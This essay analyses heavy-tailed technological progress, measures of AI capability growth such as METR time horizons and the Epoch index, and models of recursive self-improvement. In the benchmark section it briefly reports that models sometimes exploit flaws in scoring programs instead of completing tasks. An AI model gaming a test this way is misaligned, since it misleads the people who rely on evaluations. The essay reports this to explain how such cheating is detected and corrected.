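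Past averages also mislead. A short record usually lacks the rare, very large cases that raise the true average, so it usually understates that average. When α = 1.2, for example, the true average is six times the smallest value, and 88% of cases fall below it. More data help surprisingly little. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many cases for newborns, eight times as many when α = 1.5, and 64 times as many when α = 1.2.

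### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who calls technology heavy-tailed could mean any of these:

- **Value:** a few inventions earn most of the money.
- **Step size:** a few advances account for most of the improvement in a technology's performance.
- **Arrival:** the date of some future technology is so uncertain that very early and very late dates both remain plausible.
- **Damage:** a few disasters could do most of the harm.

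Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reviewed dozens of technologies for AI Impacts and found good examples of value without a jump and a jump without value. Penicillin was one of the most valuable medicines ever discovered, but American deaths from syphilis, one of its main uses, fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. It doesn't seem to have cured many more patients than the previous drug, though it was much less unpleasant to take. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its holds were apparently never full, and it lost money for years until its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable.

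A technology's arrival date is also a separate question from how it will improve. A forecaster could place commercial fusion power anywhere between 2035 and 2100 and still expect it to improve gradually after it arrives. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of catastrophe can dominate a cost-benefit calculation, but his argument requires harm to be heavy-tailed, which patent data cannot establish.

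Premise 2 is mainly a claim about step size. Unfortunately, most of the good statistics are about value.

### What patents are worth

In many countries, the owner of a patent has to pay regular fees to keep it in force, and each payment shows that the owner thinks the patent is worth at least that much. The economist Ariel Pakes used this in 1986 to estimate the value of several decades of European patents. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reproduces his results:

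| Country | Share of value, bottom 50% of patents | Share of value, top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1.8% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 3.3% | 56% |
| Germany | 7.3% | 47% |

If these values followed a power law, the top-10% shares would imply an α of about 1.2 for France, 1.3 for Britain and 1.5 for Germany. But the bottom half of French patents would then hold about 11% of the value, whereas Pakes estimated less than 2%. A log-normal with the same top share gives 4%, which is still too high but much closer. A power law therefore describes ordinary patents poorly, but researchers still disagree about the few most valuable ones. An early survey of German patent holders favored the log-normal for these too. Silverberg and Verspagen, in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, applied extreme-value statistics, methods designed for the largest cases in a sample, and argued that the tail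 does follow a power law far enough out.

The skew extends beyond patents. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) compared eight data sets and found that the top 10% of cases accounted for 48% to 93% of the returns. Two of the sets covered new drugs, 98 from the 1970s and 66 from the early 1980s. Some of the others gave only size classes, so Scherer and his co-authors estimated the top share by assuming a particular curve, which makes those figures a little less independent than they look. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that governments should judge a research program by its few big successes and not hold its many failures against it. They also warned that total returns vary substantially even across a large portfolio of projects, because one more or one fewer big success still changes the total.

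This unevenness may matter for a whole economy. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2012), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, valued American firms' patents from 1926 to 2010 by how each firm's share price responded to news about them. They added up these values and found that innovation explains a significant part of the medium-run swings in growth and productivity. With hundreds of thousands of patents, the ups and downs should mostly cancel out if inventions are small and arrive independently, so either some are very large or valuable ones arrive in clusters. The measure cannot distinguish these possibilities. It also captures what a patent is worth to its owner, and Kogan and colleagues link innovation to "creative destruction", in which part of one firm's gain comes at other firms' expense.

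There is strong evidence that the value of patents is heavy-tailed, but this only weakly suggests that performance is too, because a patent's value depends so much on who owns it. IESE Business School describes a 2002 Coca-Cola patent on a dispenser that carbonates drinks on demand. Later patents cited it only four times in a decade, a sign that it contributed little technically, yet Coca-Cola's size and distribution put the patent in the top 1% of its class for economic value.

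### Jumps worth a century

The most direct evidence on the size of individual advances comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Grace and her colleagues extended until 2020. They collected technologies that might have improved abruptly, found historical data on their performance, and measured each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Because only five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

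Grace and her colleagues found 88 discontinuities across 38 trends, each a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were worth at least a century. Many of the trends were short or noisy, so Grace also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that passed this test: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor.

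Nuclear weapons are the most famous case. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to improve from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as about 7,000 years of progress in one step. Grace suggests several causes, including a newly discovered source of energy, a sudden increase in spending, and a chain reaction that doesn't work below a critical mass. The jump depends on the measure, since it is unclear whether nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper.

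On average, the large and clear jumps were 1.4% of the data points in a trend and contributed 14% of its progress. The true figure for technology in general is probably lower than 14%, because AI Impacts picked trends that people thought contained jumps. Patent values are more concentrated, since under a power law with α = 1.2, the top 1.4% of patents would hold about half of the total value. Grace lists the full distribution of step sizes as an open question, so we don't yet know whether it follows a power law.

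The size of a jump also depends on which curve one extends from past data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the warships used for comparison had been growing almost hyperbolically, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend.

In AI, progress looks smooth. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the current boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the contest's short history. An earlier review by Grace, quoted in Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that algorithms for chess, Go and several mathematical problems also tended to improve in small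 increments.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the faster a field moves, the larger a jump must be to equal ten years of progress. If a quantity doubles every seven months, an advance has to multiply it by about 145,000 in one step to count as a ten-year discontinuity. A fiftyfold jump would be only a little over three years ahead of the trend, so it would not appear on the list, although any regulator would notice it.

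### Where AI's efficiency gains came from

Within AI, training efficiency is the best place to look for large advances. Developers train a language model by having it predict text, and they measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is a doubling about every nine months, which looks like the result of a steady stream of inventions.

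In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind that progress. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing each model then needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 8, not the 22 expected from multiplying the separate gains, because their effects overlapped.

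Most of the 22,000 was still missing. To explain it, Gundlach and colleagues trained two kinds of model at a range of sizes: the LSTM, a design that reads text one word at a time, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which handles a whole passage at once and underlies nearly all current language models. Prediction error fell as computing increased, but not equally fast. With ten times the computing, the part of the error that training can remove fell by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. It needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's computing at an easy performance target and one-twenty-ninth at a harder one. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2023 gave this account:

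| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The middle row is a correction that DeepMind published in 2022. Developers had been following an earlier rule for dividing computing power between model size and training text, which made their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. By this estimate, two changes account for 88% of the explained gain. If the unexplained remainder came entirely from small improvements, they would still account for 72% of the full 22,000-fold gain.

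The total is very uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of what current systems have. Changing the gap between the two curves by a quarter in either direction gives a total as low as 485 or as high as almost 36,000, even when the curves stay fixed at a point inside the measured range. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The share from the two changes varies less. It was 89% in the first version and 88% in the second, and it stayed above half in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

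Ho, whose estimate prompted this discussion, responded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He accepts that a handful of changes might explain much of the measured gain, and says almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading. But he calls it heroic to extend the curves across five orders of magnitude. He also thinks better training data explains a lot, since models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute.

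Patel and Han combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. These results differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison left out the biggest change in the other study. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so they could not detect gains from better text. Data also seem to have improved in moderate steps, about 1.5-fold a year, which would make overall progress less concentrated than the 88% figure suggests. It is unclear how much of this carries over to frontier models, because Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models.

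Others find the concentration believable. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have contributed only about a tenfold gain, though he says he has never trained a language model. He checks this against a recent small model that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He roughly splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the concentration. They credited "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word, with a constant twofold gain, but later studies found sevenfold and twentyfold gains that grow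 with scale.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the same pattern in a passage Byrnes quotes. He writes that laboratories often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold. It takes nearly thirteen 1.2-fold improvements, compounded, to equal one tenfold improvement.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms helped most at large scale, but suggests that this may be because developers were scaling up and looked for algorithms that suited large scale. If computing power had stayed fixed, researchers might have found different algorithms. In that case, the algorithms found so far would reflect researchers' priorities as much as the range of algorithms available to find.

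### A quiet record and a smooth trend

Suppose a technology has advanced in a hundred steps, each drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance that the next hundred steps include a new record is one-half, whether the tail is heavy or thin, because the largest of the two hundred is as likely to come late as early. The tail determines how far a new record exceeds the old one. If the steps were distributed like newborns' weights, a new record would typically be a few percent larger. If they followed a power law with α = 1.2, it would have a one-in-ten chance of being almost seven times as large or more. A long history without big jumps is therefore good evidence against a future one only if we already know the tail is thin, and nobody knows that for AI.

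A smooth trend is also a poor guide because it can come from one large step. According to Gundlach and colleagues, developers adopted the Transformer once and then gained more from it each time they increased their computing, which looked like constant invention from outside. In a series of modern Transformers that use mixture of experts, each trained with more computing than the last, efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Anyone who extended the 63% into a period of flat computing budgets would expect progress that might never come. Forethought points out that larger budgets may make entirely new algorithms worthwhile, so the past rate could also underestimate progress and is weak evidence for either a slow or a fast future.

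Jumps can also coincide with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of AI Impacts' trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the ceramic materials of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year after them. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, it is risky to assume that progress will settle down in the years after a jump.

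Heavy tails are no reason to expect a jump soon, however. Large, clear jumps occurred about once per thousand years of data in each trend, so someone watching fifty such trends would see one roughly every twenty years. The modern rate is probably higher, because many of those years are ancient and poorly recorded. Some jumps can also be predicted by tracking the right quantity. The intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, and earlier records for crossing the Atlantic showed no sign of the change. But rockets had been improving for years, and a missile has to travel extremely fast to coast across an ocean. As Grace notes, anyone who plotted rocket speeds separately could have predicted that the crossing time would drop sharply as soon as a rocket had the range.

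## How fast AI systems are improving now

The most widely cited evidence for premise 3, that AI is improving fast, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

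A time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for how long an AI system can keep working. When a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a task that takes a person two hours, it usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method, which has four steps:

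1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, six times each, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50% or 80%.
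4. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The tasks vary greatly in length. Looking up a fact takes a person a few minutes, while speeding up a Python program by moving it to a graphics processor takes a specialist about eight hours, according to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

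The curve in step 3 is a logistic regression:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, a reflects the model's ability, and b measures how much harder tasks get each time their length doubles. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies b is about 0.6. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of 24 minutes or less.

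This method does not force the result to be exponential. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR uses release dates only to draw the plot, so the straight line is a finding.

### Three doubling times from one series

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170. These are some of the results:

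| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

The full series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of about two seconds. Its doubling time depends heavily on where one starts the line:

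| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Accelerating growth would produce this pattern, but each later start date also leaves fewer models to fit the trend to. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023 and none for the period since 2024. METR suggested in its 2025 paper that the trend might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*.

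Estimates of the pace can also change within months as new models come out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought eight-hour horizons would be possible by then, and he described progress as "probably somewhat faster than the historical rate" but not much faster. Five months later, with several newer models included, METR estimated a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones.

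The estimated doubling time depends almost as much on the choice of tasks as on the choice of dates. For largely the same AI models since 2023, the old tasks give a doubling time of 165 days and the new tasks give 131 days. Replacing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. They found that difficulty rises steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent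 acceleration around 2024 may come from the set of tasks used rather than from faster progress in AI.

The speedup probably doesn't all come from the tasks, because the horizon also grew faster above the easy stretch than below it. It doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, a range almost entirely below the stretch, and every four months or slightly less between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a range entirely above it. Comparing pairs of models is crude, but the difference is large.

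The long tasks that support this faster rate also have the least reliable timings. METR measured how long people took for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried such uncertainty through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same.

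An error that grows with task length would change the chart's slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown even faster than the chart shows.

### The top of the scale

METR's time-horizon estimates rose quickly in early 2026. METR first estimated a horizon of about 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, then lowered it to about 12 in March after correcting a curve-fitting mistake. The correction cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, and the horizon has doubled more than six times since GPT-4, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

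On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The longest task would take a person about 30 hours, and few are close to that length. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, there are hardly any failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

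METR's tasks became too easy for the best models about when the trend implied they would. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Going from there to 16 hours, the limit of what the tasks could measure, takes 1.6 doublings. At METR's two faster rates that is five to seven months, which implies a date between April and June 2026. METR introduced the original set of tasks in March 2025, and even with the additions of January 2026, it gave usable measurements of the best models for little more than a year.

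Another set of tests, which became too easy sooner, measures a model's time horizon when it has to answer at once, without first writing out its reasoning. The same researchers' median forecast, using data from 2019 to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, was tested in September 2026, five months after the forecast's data ended. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes and, with more confidence, between 8 minutes and an hour. The estimate is imprecise because Astra completed nearly all the tasks, but even 8 minutes is above the median forecast for 2028.

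Even steady exponential growth uses up a fixed set of tasks quickly, so the short lives of benchmarks are not further evidence of acceleration. At a doubling time of 131 days, a benchmark needs tasks about seven times longer to last one more year. For METR, that would mean going from 16-hour tasks to tasks of about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so one such task would take more than 400 hours of skilled work before any AI model had tried it.

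METR released an updated version of its time horizon plot, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in November 2026. In its title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

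### The Epoch Capabilities Index and cyber tasks

A capability index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses 37 benchmarks. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best predict which models did well on which benchmarks. This makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, and to keep measuring progress on harder benchmarks when others become too easy.

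Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in the spring of 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. It has kept close to that rate since. The index gained about 14 points a year from late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference is small, and the two versions do not use identical data.

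The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. This comparison checks that the two measures are consistent, but it doesn't independently confirm the pace, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR tested.

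Claude Mythos Preview briefly looked like the start of another acceleration. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. But outside estimates that converted its score to Epoch's scale put it on the existing trend. The results differ partly because Anthropic had been behind its competitors on the index, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, thought the most plausible explanation for the jump was a fluke or an unusually large training run.

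He also predicted that, if Anthropic's index was a good guide, Mythos would have an 80% horizon of about six hours on METR's tasks. Naam's chart shows a horizon of four hours, which is still about four times the one hour that Todd gives for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Mythos was therefore well ahead of the trend on this kind of work, but one model is not enough evidence to tell whether the trend has changed.

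The AI Security Institute's revised doubling time for cyber tasks, now under five months, also suggests faster progress. It is not fully independent of METR's result, because both organizations tested the same companies' models on computer tasks, and METR's set includes cybersecurity.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems in a format that companies have not focused on in training. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

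Reinforcement learning is a likely cause of this pattern. Developers have a model attempt many problems and reward the attempts that succeed, which works best when a program can check the answer. Code can be tested immediately, whereas the quality of a research plan may not be clear for a year. Companies greatly expanded this kind of training after 2024, so we should expect the fastest gains on tasks that a program can check, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks.

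### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most work. METR found that AI systems did worse on "messier" tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when the work was judged as a whole by people rather than by a scoring program. The people METR timed had little background in each task, so METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

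Naam estimates that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. The OpenAI figure already allows for badly specified tasks and faulty tools. On METR's tasks, Mythos reaches 80% success on work that takes people four hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure.

This gap depends partly on which people AI is compared with. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the code may finish a task up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, that difference could explain most of the 15-fold gap, even if AI did the work equally well in both cases. But a company deciding whether to give a task to AI would compare it with the company's own experts, so Naam's lower figures are the better guide for many practical questions.

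Naam also argues that AI is improving much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for research tasks within the company:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve like METR's to these four numbers, with each group of tasks at its middle length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, slower than METR's recent rates but faster than its rate since 2019. The same curves support Naam's argument about the 80% horizon, which rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are less reliable, though, because they lie far outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, which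 would hide some of the progress. On this evidence, AI is improving quickly at real research tasks, but its reliability may be improving much more slowly.

A model with a 50% success rate is unreliable overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a model can be very useful to someone who knows which tasks it reliably completes, but anyone else has to check all its work.

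Requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. If the logistic curve holds and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the others, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

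Cheating is another source of error. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR searches for suspicious runs and has several people review and rescore them. With b = 0.6, rescoring one success in five as a failure near a model's horizon lowers its success rate there from 50% to 40% and shortens the horizon by more than a third. The estimates also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. When METR switched to different software, the estimated horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9 to 6, although some of this was chance.

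### "Twice as fast" on which scale?

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The claim is based on test scores, and it is not obvious what it means for test scores to improve twice as fast.

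Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the term has no clear meaning. Benchmarks have no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer. One more point on a benchmark could reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one, so benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose three models, released a year apart, score 130, 137 and 151 on a capability index. Assume also that five points equal one doubling of the time horizon and that b is 0.6.

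| Measure | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Gain in year 2 ÷ gain in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 130 | 137 | 151 | 2 |
| 50% time horizon | 1 hour | 2.6 hours | 18 hours | about 10 |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 70% | 93% | about 1.1 |

Depending on the measure, progress doubled, increased tenfold or stayed almost the same, even though every row describes the same models. The time horizon has a unit that people understand, but the percentage of one-hour tasks that a model completes is also a natural measure, and here it shows almost no acceleration.

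Lewis is right that a claim like "twice as fast" needs a stated scale, but his argument does less to weaken the claim that AI is improving fast. A regulator mostly needs to know when models will be able to do particular things, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, and for that it is enough to know which models can do them and when they came out. In 2023, the best models failed at most programming tasks that would take a person more than a few minutes. By 2026, the best models completed most of those that take a person several hours. That is fast on any scale, even though the tasks are tidier than real work. Progress would still be fast if every horizon were ten times too long, because the 2026 horizon would then be more than an hour and GPT-4's about 20 seconds.

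Acceleration is harder to establish, but the evidence for a change around 2024 is fairly good. METR's measure, which rates tasks by how long they take people, and Epoch's index, which does not use human working time, both bend upward at about that date. A stretched scale can make steady progress look like gradual acceleration, but it can produce a sudden bend only if the scale changes abruptly at that point. METR's scale does change abruptly between 2 and 30 minutes, but this would not explain the bend in Epoch's index. Both measures cover many of the same models and are weighted toward computer tasks, so the safest conclusion is that progress sped up in programming, mathematics and other work that a program can check. For work that depends on judgment, there is too little data from before 2024 to tell.

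There is much less evidence of a further acceleration in 2026. Mythos and Astra each scored higher than expected on particular tests, but the broadest index has risen at a nearly constant rate for about two years.

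## Why AI that does AI research could speed progress up further

Steady progress could still accelerate if AI systems took over the research that produces it. This is premise 4, usually called recursive self-improvement. Economists study it with an equation they first used for human inventors.

### From human labour to AI labour

The equation extends Jones's model of how existing technology helps new research:

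dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed amount of computing power can do. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their total output by only about 50%, because some of them work on the same things. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

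As in Jones's version, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

AI changes where the labour comes from. If AI systems do all the research on chips with total computing power C, then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with a returns parameter of r = 1 + λ − β. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It allows three outcomes:

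- If λ is smaller than β, then r is below 1. Ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and each doubling of A takes longer than the last.
- If λ equals β, then r is 1 and growth is exponential.
- If λ is larger than β, then r is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the doublings instead require two, three and four and a half papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings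 would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Forethought deliberately holds computing power constant. New chip factories take years to build, so a feedback loop that needed them would be slow. A loop that needs only better software could be much faster, and more chips would speed it up further.

### Estimates of the feedback

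λ and β are hard to measure separately, but researchers can estimate their ratio, λ/β, from history. This ratio, written here as q, is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Davidson and his co-authors write it as r, but it is a different quantity from the exponent r above, although q is above 1 exactly when that exponent is.

The estimates of q that Forethought collected vary widely: 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The image-recognition estimate is based on the best data, but even it has a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's own guess for AI software was 1 to 4, which it lowered to 0.5 to 2 to account for computing power staying constant.

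Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the image-recognition figure and adjusted it step by step:

| Step | Multiply by | Estimate of q |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | about 0.75 | 3 |
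| No larger hardware for which to find new algorithms | 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | about 0.7 | 1.2 |

Their final range for q is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1. The central figure is sensitive to the choices behind it. Leaving out the second line of the table would give 0.6, and leaving out the third would give 0.8. The factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would put q at 1.02, almost exactly on the threshold.

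*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence that q is above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but also cautions that the data are weak and the models misspecified.

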